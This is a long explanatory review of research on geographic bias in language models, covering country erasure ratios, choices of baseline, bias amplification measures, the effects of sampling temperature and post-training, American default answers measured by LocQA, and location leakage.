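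These percentages do not have to add up to 100, because one answer can mention dishes from ten countries. The model could have included Nigeria without dropping another country. The figures are rough because there were only five questions per topic. GPT-4o's figures also probably contain a mistake, because each of the 29 countries has the same published result for clothing as for historical events, which looks like a copying error. GPT-4o's overall figure for Nigeria, 5%, comes entirely from those two topics.

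Models also leave out large parts of the world in narrower tasks. According to *Where Should I Study?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B recommended universities in 48% of the world's countries and Gemma in 17.4%. India has one of the world's largest university systems, but its representation score was zero for every model tested. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) describes a test in which people and six models chose a successful country and wrote about it. About 8% of the people chose an African country, but Gemini 1.5 was the only model that ever did. Between 57% and 100% of the models' choices were Asian countries, so the models did not favour the United States or Europe in this test.

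*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 105 models, including recent ones such as GPT-6.1, the instruction "Name a country" and allowed them one word. The most common answer made up 31% of the total, and Japan, France and Canada were among the favourites. The United States came up only twice in 820 answers. It has about 4% of the world's population and more English speakers than any other country, so it would be well inside the erasure set whether answers were compared with population or with number of English speakers. In an older psychological study, American students asked to name a country chose their own 66% of the time.

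This is hard to reconcile with the finding that models follow their training text, which mentions the United States constantly. The results probably differ because Schwöbel and colleagues tested base models, whereas most of Parikh's were chatbots. Parikh used 96 prompts of this kind, such as "Name a tree", and compared the answers with how common each word is in general text. The models' favourite answer was the most common of the candidate words in only 14 categories. For the few models whose developers have released intermediate versions, Parikh could also see when the favourites emerged. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B gave the favourite answer 23% of the time. This rose to 54% after training on sample conversations and changed little in later stages.

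Some of that jump comes from the model learning to answer questions at all, and the base models already ranked many of the favourites highly. The figures also combine all the categories, so they do not show what happened with countries. Still, they are a good reason not to assume that the 2023 results apply to present-day chatbots.

*Location Not Found* (2026) compares countries that share a language. The logarithm of a country's number of speakers explained 41% of the variation in how strongly models leaned towards it, while the number itself explained 14%. If attention to a country grows this way, each tenfold increase in speakers adds only a fixed amount, so the largest countries will get less than their proportional share. That would fit Nigeria and Pakistan, which both have many English speakers, but it does not help to explain Eswatini.

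### What a ratio leaves out

Few people would say that chatbots are erasing the United States, although its ratio in Parikh's test is more extreme than the threshold that put Pakistan and Nigeria in the set. Nothing in the formula explains the difference. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) try to explain it in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*. They reviewed nine papers on erasure in language technology and found that most left important parts of the idea unstated. They propose a definition with six components, which a researcher has to fill in before measuring anything. In their definition, a system erases something if it plays it down compared with an alternative that does less to repeat some existing pattern of neglect or injustice.

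The table lists the components and how Liu and colleagues fill them in for the study by Schwöbel and colleagues.

| Component | What a researcher has to specify | In the 2023 study |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Who or what the system may be erasing | Geographic identities |
| Object of analysis | Where to look for the erasure | Probabilities of country names after prompts like "I live in" |
| Background conditions | Existing patterns that the system should not repeat | Not stated; perhaps global inequalities in how visible countries are |
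| Base knowledge | Information that the output ought to reflect | Population statistics for English speakers |
| Alternative | A better output that repeats those patterns less | Probabilities that match the shares of English speakers |
| De-emphasis | How the output plays down the target compared with the alternative | The factor by which the model under-predicts a country |

The main gap is in the third row. Schwöbel and colleagues mention that social scientists study erasure in connection with colonialism, but they do not say what part this plays in their measure. Liu and colleagues argue that without such an explanation, it is unclear why the probabilities should match the population rather than, for example, where the model's users live. They also find it unclear whether erasure harms countries or the English speakers in them. The distinction matters for a country like China, which has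 more than a billion people but relatively few English speakers for its size, so a model could name it very rarely without it entering the erasure set.

Background conditions also distinguish Uganda's case from that of the United States. Western media and reference works have long paid little attention to Uganda, and a model that hardly ever names it continues that pattern. The United States has no comparable history of being overlooked, so a chatbot that named it more often when asked for a country would not be correcting any neglect. Naming it in two of 820 answers is therefore not erasure by this definition. The low count may even be a sign of prominence, if the country seems too obvious an example to give.

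The ratio also doesn't measure what people read. Hardly anyone uses a chatbot to complete the words "I live in". The probabilities matter if they affect text that people do read, and Liu and colleagues ask why they are the right thing to examine. Schwöbel and colleagues partly answer this. They argue that the usual ways of picking words widen the skew, so a country with a low probability will be named even less often in the generated text than its probability implies. That is reasonable for base models completing such sentences, but Parikh's results suggest that it doesn't tell us much about a chatbot answering a question.

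Sometimes a single answer is enough to show erasure, without a distribution. If someone asks for the members of the Southern African Customs Union, the right answer is Botswana, Eswatini, Lesotho, Namibia and South Africa, so an answer without Eswatini is incomplete. Here the base knowledge is a fixed list and the better alternative is obvious. Liu and colleagues recommend more work on tasks of this sort, such as translation and summarising, where the source text determines what the output should include.

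A system can also play a country down while naming it often. Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, distinguish omission, where a culture does not appear, from simplification, where it appears in one dimension only. To study simplification, they had models describe 50 cities. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, the descriptions contained less about culture for cities in the global South. *Richer Output for Richer Countries* (2024) reports a similar contrast in generated stories. Stories for North America mentioned about twice as many places as those for sub-Saharan Africa, and output tended to be more distinctive for countries that appear more often in the Pile. In both studies the researchers chose which places the models wrote about, so counting country names would not have revealed these differences.

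A weakness of the six components is that they do not produce a number or settle disagreements. One researcher might take colonial history as the background for Nigeria, while another might note that Nigeria dominates coverage of west Africa and worry about Benin or Togo instead. They could then disagree about which country a model is erasing, even when looking at the same output. Liu and colleagues accept that such judgements are normative. A ratio also requires judgement, because researchers must choose the true shares and the threshold, but they can then apply it to any model with open probabilities and get the same result.

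## Over-represented compared with what?

About 11.5% of the entities in the text that Faisal and Anastasopoulos generated with language models were American. Whether that share is too large depends on the baseline, and reasonable baselines range from under 0.5% to more than 25%.

### Eight baselines for one number

The simplest baseline gives every country the same share. The United Nations General Assembly does this with votes, giving India and Tuvalu one each, although India has more than 100,000 times as many people. The generated text included 246 countries and territories, so an equal share would be 0.41%, and the American share was 28 times that.

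A world population baseline gives equal weight to each person instead of each country. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's people, so 11.5% is 2.7 times its share of population. A baseline can also be a compromise between the two, like the allocation of seats in the European Parliament, where Germany has about 150 times as many people as Malta but only 16 times as many seats. The logarithmic pattern in *Location Not Found* is a compromise of this kind.

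Schwöbel and colleagues used speakers of the prompt's language as the baseline. For a Spanish model they would count Spanish speakers, because Spanish-speaking countries should be more likely after "Vivo en". Roughly a fifth of the world's English speakers live in the United States, though estimates depend on how well someone must speak English to count. By this standard 11.5% is too low, at about 0.6 times the US share of English speakers. The comparison is not quite fair, because BLOOM also wrote in seven other languages.

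A company might want its chatbot to mention places in proportion to how many of its users live there. Nobody knows where the users of GPT-2 and BLOOM were, since anyone could download the models. This baseline can also become circular. If a chatbot is of little use in Uganda, few Ugandans will use it, and their small number will then seem to justify leaving Uganda out.

Economic output is a reasonable guide to what people write about, because rich countries have more of the firms, films and universities that others discuss. Output helps explain a skew in text, but it is a weaker reason to consider the skew fair. The United States produces about 26% of the world's output at market exchange rates, or about 15% after adjusting for price differences between countries. The American share of the generated text is below both figures.

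Real news would show how often journalists mention each country. The collection Faisal and Anastasopoulos used can't be used to estimate the American share, because they balanced it across countries.

Checking whether a model has added to a skew requires its training text. There seems to be no published count of American entities in the training text of GPT-2 or BLOOM. A rough substitute is the count in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) of countries identified in the captions of large image collections. The American share was 21.18% in RedCaps, 16.30% in COYO-700M, 14.59% in the English part of WIT, 13.55% in DataComp1B and 9.99% in CC12M. Such counts can be unreliable. Iceland came first in CC12M, with 10.24%, perhaps because of repeated captions from a few websites.

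The last baseline is the equal share that the prompts called for, about 1.5% for each of the 67 countries. The American share was 7.7 times that. This ratio fits the experiment best because it reflects how much the models brought the United States into text about other places.

| Baseline | American share of the baseline | 11.5% divided by that share |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, 246 countries and territories | 0.41% | 28 |
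| Equal shares, 67 countries in the prompts | 1.5% | 7.7 |
| World population | 4.2% | 2.7 |
| World output, adjusted for purchasing power | about 15% | 0.8 |
| English speakers | about 20% | 0.6 |
| World output, market exchange rates | about 26% | 0.4 |
| Captions in five image collections | 10% to 21% | 0.5 to 1.2 |
| Users of the models | unknown | |
| Real news | unknown | |

Even with an agreed baseline, the ranking of countries depends on whether one divides each country's share by the baseline or subtracts the baseline from it. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the countries of a set of personas, or descriptions of imaginary people. The United States has 17.53% of them, about four times its share of world population, and Sweden has 3.54%, about 27 times its share. Subtracting instead ranks the United States above Sweden, with an excess of about 13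 percentage points compared with about three. China is under-represented on either calculation, with 0.23% of the personas and about 17% of the world's people.

### Matching the baseline to the task

A request for the world's ten largest economies has a correct answer, and Malawi's absence from it is not a skew. Economic output is the only relevant baseline, and it is used only to rank the countries. A model that mentioned countries in proportion to population would give a wrong answer.

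A story set in an unnamed town has no correct country, so over-representation can only be judged across many stories. If a publisher wants a thousand stories for schools in Kenya, the readers' surroundings are a sensible baseline. For an anthology meant to show children the whole world, something closer to an equal share for each country would be better, since a collection in proportion to population would set about a third of its stories in India and China.

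Suppose the Spanish speaker in Peru from Faisal and Anastasopoulos's example wants invented customer complaints to train a program for a phone company in Lima. She needs text that mentions places about as often as real complaints from Lima do. Most of those places would be in Peru, though a complaint might occasionally mention a call to a cousin in Miami. World population would not suit this task as a baseline, and neither would the number of Spanish speakers, which would put far more of the complaints in Mexico than in Peru.

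Some output is lopsided by any of these standards. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang et al., 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city in the world. "Random" could mean that every city has the same chance, or every country, or every inhabitant, but none of these would give Valparaíso again and again. The example also shows that a model can concentrate on one answer without favouring a powerful country.

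### Amplification and reproduction

When the baseline is the training text, a model that matches it has reproduced the skew, and a model that exceeds it has amplified the skew. The usual way of measuring the difference comes from research on gender in images. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, used photographs labelled with an activity and the person doing it. For each activity o and gender g, they calculated a bias score

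b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

where c counts the images with that activity and gender, and the sum runs over both genders. In the training images, women did about 66% of the cooking. In the labels that the trained model gave to new images, they did 84% of it, so the model amplified the association by 18 percentage points.

The overall measure averages these differences over all activities, counting only the gender that was already in the majority for each. The average was five percentage points. Only 45.75% of the activities showed any amplification, even in the study that made the idea well known.

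The same calculation works for countries and topics. Suppose the United States accounts for 40% of country mentions in training sentences about cinema (an invented figure). A model reproduces this skew if the United States has the same share in the model's own sentences about cinema, and amplifies it if the share rises to 55%.

*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) identifies several faults in the 2017 measure, some of which matter for countries. One is that the measure ignores how common each group is overall. Men appeared in 56% of the images with ovens, so the measure associated ovens with men. But the collection had about two and a half times as many men as women, so men appeared with ovens less often than chance would predict. Counting country mentions has the same problem. If the United States makes up 30% of all country mentions but 20% of those in sentences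 about football, it may be the most common country in those sentences and still be under-represented there.

Wang and Russakovsky also noticed that the model had labelled 75.6% of people as men when the true figure was 71.2%. When they moved the cut-off for "man" until the rates matched, the amplification score fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Nearly all of the apparent amplification had come from a slight general tendency to answer "man". Correcting for such a tendency makes sense in research on gender associations, but could miss the effect in research on geographic favouritism, where a general tendency to answer "United States" is what is being studied.

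Their replacement separates two directions. In the notation of *Men Also Do Laundry* (2022), it averages

yΔ + (1 − y)(−Δ)

over all pairs of a group and a task. Here y is 1 if the pair occurs together more often than chance in the training data and 0 if not, and Δ is the change from the data to the model's predictions. A common pair that becomes more common raises the score, and so does a rare pair that becomes rarer. For one direction, Δ measures how the group affects the predicted task, and for the other, how the task affects the predicted group. With countries, a model that is told to write about Kenya and produces too many safaris is amplifying from country to topic. A model that is told to write about cinema and names the United States too often is amplifying from topic to country. Only the latter is geographic favouritism.

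The directional score has a limitation too. According to *DPA* (2024), it stays at zero when the dataset is perfectly balanced, whatever the model predicts. A collection with 100 news sentences for every country is close to perfectly balanced. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) has since extended directional measurement to generated image captions, which are closer to the free text that studies of countries examine.

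The two fields differ more deeply in whether their tasks have a single correct answer. A photograph of a man cooking has a correct label, so a model that made no mistakes would show no amplification. Accuracy can't determine how often a model should name each country, because "Name a country" has no single correct answer. Wang and Russakovsky's measure also treats the patterns in the data as the goal, so a model with no amplification is still as skewed as its training text. They warn that this makes the measure a poor guide to the fair distribution of resources.

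### What the country studies can show

Among the studies of countries, Schwöbel and colleagues came closest to testing for amplification when they compared GPT-NeoX with its training text. Their result suggests that the model reproduces the imbalance in that text rather than amplifying it. But they compared the model's probabilities for each country after phrases such as "I live in" with all mentions of that country in the training text. The two can differ even if the model copies its training text perfectly. For example, newspapers often mention North Korea, but few people write online that they live there. A stricter test would count only the mentions that follow "I live in" and similar phrases.

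Developers often keep the training text secret, so *Evaluation of Geographical Distortions in Language Models* uses a model's vocabulary as an indirect guide to which names were frequent in it. The paper checks which of the world's 4,916 cities with more than 100,000 people are in the vocabulary. BERT's includes London and Paris but not Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. The test is coarse because it records only whether a city is present, and vocabularies differ in size. BERT's has 30,522 entries, while the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa has 250,002.

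The same study calls a country "over-represented" if the training text covers it well and the models know it well. Its finding that Western countries are over-represented therefore does not show amplification, as it would if the study used the word in Faisal and Anastasopoulos's sense.

Nayeem and Rafiei traced American English from training text to generated answers, which is the right design for this question. However, they counted individual words in the training text but classified whole answers as American or British, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Their results show that both the training text and the answers favour American English, but not whether the answers favour it more.

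### How sampling amplifies a skew

A model can reproduce its training text perfectly and still generate text that is more skewed, because of the way the software picks words. The main setting is the temperature T. If p_i is the probability of option i, the software draws it with probability

p_i^(1/T) / Σ p_j^(1/T)

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as they are. At 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives three countries probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, in line with its training text. The squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.46. Dividing each square by 0.46 gives the third row of the table.

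| Setting | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Always the likeliest | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.5, country C has lost more than three quarters of its share, although nothing in the model has changed. If the software always takes the likeliest option, only country A remains. For any two options, the temperature raises the ratio of their probabilities to the power 1/T. A ninefold gap, like the one between Canada and Pakistan in GPT-2, becomes 81-fold at 0.5 and threefold at 2. (The software applies the temperature at every token, so this is exact only for names that are a single token.)

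Raising the temperature is an imperfect remedy because it makes every unlikely word more probable, including nonsense. Banayeeanzade and colleagues measured this with requests that have a known set of valid answers. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random American state, the model ranked the tokens that could lead to a state above those that could not, but gave most of the probability to a few of them. With a filter that kept exactly as many tokens as there were valid ones, they could get every state about equally often without any errors. Ordinary filters could not do this because they have no information about how many answers are valid. Much the same may be true of country names, which also form a short and familiar list, but the experiment did not test them.

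### How post-training amplifies a skew

Post-training can change the probabilities before any sampling takes place. One common method gives each answer a reward, based on human judgements, and penalises the model for moving away from the base model. The ideal result of such training is

new probability of y ∝ base probability of y × exp(r(y) / β)

where r(y) is the reward for answer y and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the base model is equally likely to name Japan and Kenya, and the reward for Japan is higher by 0.1. With β at 0.1, Japan becomes 2.7 times as likely as Kenya. With β at 0.02, it becomes about 150 times as likely. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, point out that even a slight majority among the people who judge the answers can create such a gap.

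The judges do not need any opinion about countries for this to happen. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, examined 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had marked as equally correct. The raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, where typical means more probable according to a base model. If the reward includes α times the logarithm of the base probability, and the answers are otherwise equally good, the formula becomes

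new probability of y ∝ (base probability of y)^(1 + α/β)

which has the same form as the one for temperature. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and the model behaves as though someone had permanently set its temperature to 0.5. The most common country would become more common, and the rest would fade.

When Zhang and colleagues prompted a model to name an American state, it produced California 95% of the time, Texas 4.8% and Ohio 0.2%. In RedPajama, a public collection of training text, mentions are spread over all 50 states, so the model clearly amplified California's share. When the researchers instead prompted it for several states with their probabilities, the answers were close to the RedPajama distribution (a KL divergence of 0.12). The model had evidently learned roughly how often each state is mentioned, but its single answers did not reflect this.

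Sharpening cannot be the whole explanation, though. Post-training must sometimes create new favourites as well as strengthen old ones. The most frequent state in RedPajama is New York, not California. The city of New York probably inflates that count, but in Parikh's one-word answers, too, the favourite was usually not the most common word.

The choice of post-training data seems to matter a lot. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 15 tasks such as summarising, mathematics and creative writing. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The version trained to reason before answering kept 38% of the base model's variety, and the version trained to answer directly kept 34%. The reasoning version lost most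 of its variety while learning from sample answers, which came from only two other models. Versions that learned only from rewards, without sample answers, kept 93% on average.

Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping because it consisted of different wrong answers. In creative writing, a judge preferred the two fully trained versions to the base model more than 97% of the time, although their stories had become much more alike. The study did not count countries in any of its 15 tasks, so it shows that post-training can remove most of a model's variety, but it does not show that post-training removes particular places.

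These results complicate the distinction between amplification and reproduction, because a chatbot is trained on more than one set of texts. If half of the sample stories in post-training took place in Japan, a chatbot that set half of its stories there would be amplifying its pretraining text but reproducing its post-training text. Only the developer could check this, unless the data are public. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) traces models' repeated stories about a lighthouse keeper called Elias back to training documents. Researchers could trace a preference for a country in the same way.

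A country that has disappeared from a chatbot's usual answers may still turn up in a large enough sample. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), which draws on about 1.1 million poems from 16 open models, concludes that models can produce varied poems but usually don't, and recommends asking for something unusual. This helps only if the model follows the request. Dierking and colleagues trained models to favour one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism over collectivism, and then told them to take the other side. With longer training, the models failed more often, mostly because they no longer recognised which answer belonged to that side. If the same happens with countries, a strong enough bias towards one country could persist even when the user asks for another.

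Dierking and colleagues' proposed remedy is to train a model for high rewards while keeping its answers close to a chosen distribution of views. A developer could do this with countries, but would first have to choose the baseline distribution, because the method cannot supply it.

### Larger models

Larger models know more about small countries, so we might expect them to be less skewed. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, tested a version of this idea on the models of the time. They gave each model questions such as "Where is Lima in the world?" for 39,504 places and recorded the numbers its neurons produced. They then used a simple statistical model to estimate each place's latitude and longitude from these numbers. The estimates were more accurate for larger language models on every continent.

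The inequality between countries nevertheless grew. Godey and colleagues measured it with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Here, it is zero when every country has the same error. If the average error fell from 10 to 2 in France and from 20 to 8 in Bolivia (invented figures), both errors would shrink, but Bolivia's would go from twice France's to four times. Errors tended to be smaller for countries that the training text mentioned more often, though the relationship was mild, and a place's population made no difference.

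This concerns what a model knows about where places are, not how often it names a country. Model size made little difference to erasure in the base models that Schwöbel and colleagues tested, perhaps because learning how often each country comes up takes much less capacity than learning the coordinates of 39,504 places.

Post-training may reverse the benefit of size. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had models of up to 72 billion parameters write stories that begin with "Once upon a time". Another model labelled each story with eight features, including its location, and the researchers measured the labels' variety. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger post-trained models wrote less varied stories, and asking for variety narrowed the gap without closing it. Springer and colleagues think that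 large models imitate the narrow range of sample answers more closely. The published scores average all eight features, and a fairy tale's location may be a forest instead of a country, so it is unclear whether larger chatbots also name fewer countries.

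## Treating one country as the default when none is named

A model's default country is the one it assumes when the answer to a question depends on the country and the question doesn't name one. For example, the emergency phone number is 911 in the United States, 999 in the United Kingdom, 000 in Australia and 112 throughout the European Union. If a user asks "What is the emergency phone number?" and a chatbot answers only "911", it has probably assumed that the user is in the United States, although Canada and Mexico use the same number.

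Assuming the wrong country when answering a question can do more direct harm than favouring some countries as settings for stories, because people act on the answer. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, cite a report in CanadianSME about accountants who had to correct AI tax advice that applied American rules to Canadian taxpayers.

The problem is older than chatbots. In *SituatedQA*, Zhang and Choi (2021) removed the place names from existing questions, leaving ones like "When was the last time states were created?" The answer is 1959 for the United States and 1996 for Nigeria. A system that looked up its answers in Wikipedia gave the right answer for the United States in 10 of 42 cases, for India in 2 of 20, and for rarely mentioned places in about 3%. Zhang and Choi conclude that such systems assume the user is in the United States or India,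 though the evidence for India is only two correct answers.

### Knowing a local answer and giving it

A model may give the American answer because it hasn't learned the local one, or because it has learned both and defaults to the American one. Repeating the question with the country named helps distinguish these cases. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered "orange". When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered "green".

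They measured the difference on seven models, using pairs of options such as an American and a Russian first name:

gap = P(local answer | "I live in X" and the question in English) − P(local answer | the question in the local language)

The gap was usually more than 10 percentage points and reached 68 for Bengali in one small model. It was 35 points for a version of Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters and 22 for one with 27 billion.

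The two conditions differ in language as well as in whether they name the country, so some of the gap could come from a model's weaker Bengali. But the gap shrank considerably when the researchers put a single local word, such as the name of a dish or currency, before the question. The models evidently had much of the local knowledge, but the language of the question alone was not enough to elicit it.

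Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* describes a test of mental-health chatbots, most of which gave American emergency numbers when they had no information about the user's location. Even after the researchers entered a location, only just over half could give the right number. Better guesses about where users live would not have been enough for the others to get it right.

### How LocQA measures an American default

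*Location Not Found*, by researchers at Google and two universities, presents LocQA, the largest test of default countries. Its 44 questions cover matters such as the drinking age, the currency and the date of the constitution. Annotators translated them into 12 languages and found the answers for 49 locales, for a total of 2,156 answers. A locale is a language paired with a country where at least a million people speak it natively. Spanish has 20 locales, English and French have seven each, and Japanese has one.

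The researchers put the questions to 32 models without further instructions. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then identified which of the known answers each response gave as correct. Its choices matched human judgement in 92% of the 80 cases the researchers checked.

Global bias is the tendency to give the American answer in languages other than English:

B_US = P_obs − P_exp

P_obs is the share of questions for which the response includes the American answer. P_exp is how often the American answer is also a local one, averaged over the language's locales. Subtracting P_exp allows for coincidences, such as Indonesia and the United States both having a drinking age of 21. The researchers calculated the bias for each of the 11 languages and took the average.

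Across all models, the American answer appeared in 50% of responses, compared with the 26% expected by coincidence, so the mean global bias was 0.24. Individual models ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. The researchers sorted the American answers by their role in the response.

| Type | What the model did | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Gave a correct local answer and added the American one | 17.5% |
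| Selection | Chose a local answer that is also the American one over other local answers | 8.7% |
| Erasure | Gave the American answer instead of any local one | 6.5% |
| Framing | Explained the local answer by comparison with the United States | 1.4% |

Most of the remaining American answers were simply correct for the local country too.

### When a good answer counts as bias

The largest category, intrusion, includes some sensible answers. When the researchers asked in Korean for the user's international dialling code, one model's reply listed the codes for South Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan, and noted that the answer depends on location. This reply counts towards American bias, although a Korean speaker in Los Angeles would need the American code.

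Subtracting P_exp does not solve this. P_exp is how often the American answer would appear if a model answered each question for one local country chosen at random, but a real response can contain several answers. The problem is clearest in Spanish, where LocQA's 20 locales include the United States. A model that correctly listed the answers for all 20 would include the American one every time. P_obs would then be 1, and the model would get the highest possible bias score for complete and correct responses.

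Asking which country the user means, without giving an answer, lowers a model's score because the response cannot include the American answer. Listing answers for several countries has the opposite effect. About 18% of responses contained no recognised answer, ranging from 5% to 51% between models, and models that answered more often had much higher bias scores (a correlation of 0.80). The ranking of the models stayed similar without those responses, so they don't explain most of the differences between models.

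It is also unclear whether the United States is the only country whose answers models tend to add. Gemini checked the responses only for local answers and the American one, so there is no count of how often models added Japan's or Germany's. Some of the questions are also about language. A model that says in Hebrew that the first letter of the alphabet is "A" matches the American answer, but it is following English rather than American practice.

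The 6.5% figure for erasure, or about one response in 15, is least affected by these objections. The selection result is more doubtful, since 911 is a correct answer to the Spanish question in Mexico and several other countries. Models do sometimes replace every local answer with the American one, but much less often than one might infer from the headline score of 0.24.

Wang and Suresh avoided the problem by counting responses about several countries separately. They wrote 60 short prompts on law and public services, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", and gave them to seven models in English and Chinese. They tried each prompt with three system prompts (instructions a developer puts before the conversation), and a bilingual annotator read all 2,520 responses. The table shows the results without any added system prompt.

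| Developer's country | Language | American rules | Chinese rules | Several countries | No particular country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | English | 29.2% | 0.4% | 35.0% | 34.6% |
| United States | Chinese | 0.8% | 42.9% | 7.5% | 48.8% |
| China | English | 16.1% | 7.8% | 61.1% | 13.3% |
| China | Chinese | 1.1% | 61.7% | 18.9% | 17.8% |

In Chinese, the models almost never assumed the United States. In English, they sometimes did, but most responses avoided choosing one country. When the system prompt demanded a single answer, the American default in English became much stronger, with 74.5% of responses following American rules. Under the same demand, 53.3% of the Chinese responses followed Chinese rules. Models from Chinese developers chose American rules in 81.1% of these English responses, so the default does not depend on the developer being American.

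These results are hard to reconcile with an American default in every language. However, they cover only one language besides English, and the prompts are bare phrases on legal topics, whereas LocQA uses whole questions on many subjects. An American default could still be common in other languages, such as Hindi or Indonesian.

### Large and small countries that share a language

LocQA's other measure, regional bias, compares countries within a language. For country c, it is

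B_R(c) = P_obs(c) / P_exp(c)

P_obs(c) is country c's share of all matches between the model's responses and the local answers. P_exp(c) is the share it would have if the model answered for every country equally often. Suppose Germany, Austria and Switzerland have different answers to every question, and a model gives Germany's 60% of the time and the others' 20% each. Each country's expected share is a third, so dividing observed by expected share gives Germany a score of 1.8 and the other two 0.6. The model's overall regional bias is the average distance of these scores from 1, about 0.53.

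In Spanish, the models over-represented the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In English, they favoured the United States over South Africa, New Zealand and Australia.

*Location Not Found* calls the models "demographic probability engines" because countries with more speakers tend to score higher. The relationship is logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in speakers adds only about 0.19 to a country's score. Mexico has roughly 12 times as many people as Honduras, so the fitted line would put its score only about 0.2 higher. If Honduras scored 0.8 and Mexico 1.0, the models would give Mexico's answers 1.25 times as often as Honduras's.

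Whether this is unfair to Honduras depends on the baseline. Honduras is under-represented if every country should get an equal share, but heavily over-represented, at Mexico's expense, if shares should be proportional to the number of speakers. A chatbot that must guess where a Spanish speaker lives would be right more often if it favoured Mexico far more than these models do.

The American lead in English is open to the same objection. An equal share would be about a seventh, but well over half of the English speakers in the seven locales live in the United States. India, Nigeria and Pakistan are not on the list because it includes only countries with at least a million native speakers. The result for the Democratic Republic of the Congo is more robust. The country probably has more French speakers than any other except France, so it is under-represented by either standard.

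Listing several answers distorts this measure too. If two of three countries share an answer, a model that answered for one country at random would give the shared answer two thirds of the time, so the expected shares of matches are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A model that always lists both answers matches each country equally often, so the country with the unusual answer scores 1.67 and the others score 0.83. This may partly explain why the United States comes out ahead in Spanish, if its answers are more often unusual.

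### The effects of instruction tuning

The researchers also compared base models with the same models after instruction tuning, a form of post-training. They first showed both versions three neutral examples, such as "What is 2+2?", so that the base models would answer in the right format. Tuning raised the global bias in every family of models but tended to reduce the regional bias.

They attribute both effects to tuned models listing more answers. A base model tends to name one country, while tuning for helpfulness leads a model to name several, which includes smaller countries more often but often adds the United States as well. The increase in the number of answers correlated very closely with the increase in global bias (0.95). Its correlation with the fall in regional bias was 0.47, which could easily be due to chance with so few models.

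The correlation of 0.95 fits the explanation, but it also shows how much the result depends on the scoring. Longer lists have more room for the American answer, and a single appearance anywhere in the list counts. The experiment is good evidence that tuning makes models list more answers, often including the American one, but much weaker evidence that it makes them assume the user is American. Testing that would require comparing base and tuned models on erasure alone, or on responses that give a single answer.

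### When the user names the country

LocQA repeated the questions with the country stated, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" More accurate models gave the American answer in a larger share of their errors, with a correlation of 0.49 overall and 0.64 among models that got more than 70% of the answers right.

A rising American share of errors does not mean that better models make more American errors. Suppose a weak model gets 40 of 100 answers wrong, four of them by giving the American answer, while a strong one gets ten wrong, three of them American. The American share of errors rises from 10% to 30%, but the number of American errors falls from four to three. The finding still suggests that errors of this kind disappear more slowly than others as models improve.

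Specifying a place doesn't always stop a model from defaulting to another country's style either. When Nayeem and Rafiei asked models to write in British English, the answers contained less American usage but weren't consistently free of it.

Naming the country also has a drawback in creative writing. Veselovsky and colleagues had five models write stories in several languages, with and without telling them where the user lives. When the country was given, each model's stories became more similar to one another, though only slightly for GPT-4o. A model used as a judge also rated them as more stereotypical. A user in Turkey who wants a story set there may therefore get one that gives a narrower view of the country.

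### Location leakage

A chatbot doesn't have to guess the country if the company running it supplies the user's location. But the model may then bring the country into tasks that have nothing to do with it. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, call this location leakage. When one model was told that the user was in Kiribati and asked for a metaphor involving time, it wrote that time "is a tide in Kiribati".

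Five models received 100 open-ended requests that did not depend on place, each repeated for 193 countries. The country appeared in a short user profile before the request, in the system prompt, or in both. The table shows how often the country's name then appeared in the response.

| Model | User profile | System prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.3% | 21.6% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.2% | 12.5% | 24.4% |
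| Qwen3 8B | 14.1% | 6.7% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.0% | 3.8% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5 nano | 9.3% | 12.2% | 10.3% |

Without a location, the leakage rate was at most 0.04% for every model. Col and Chan report that leakage in Llama rose by a factor of 793, but the factor is that large mainly because Llama's baseline was only eight responses out of 19,300. With 16, it would have been about half as large. The rate itself is more useful. When the country appeared in both places, nearly a third of Llama's responses mentioned it, as did about one in nine of Claude's.

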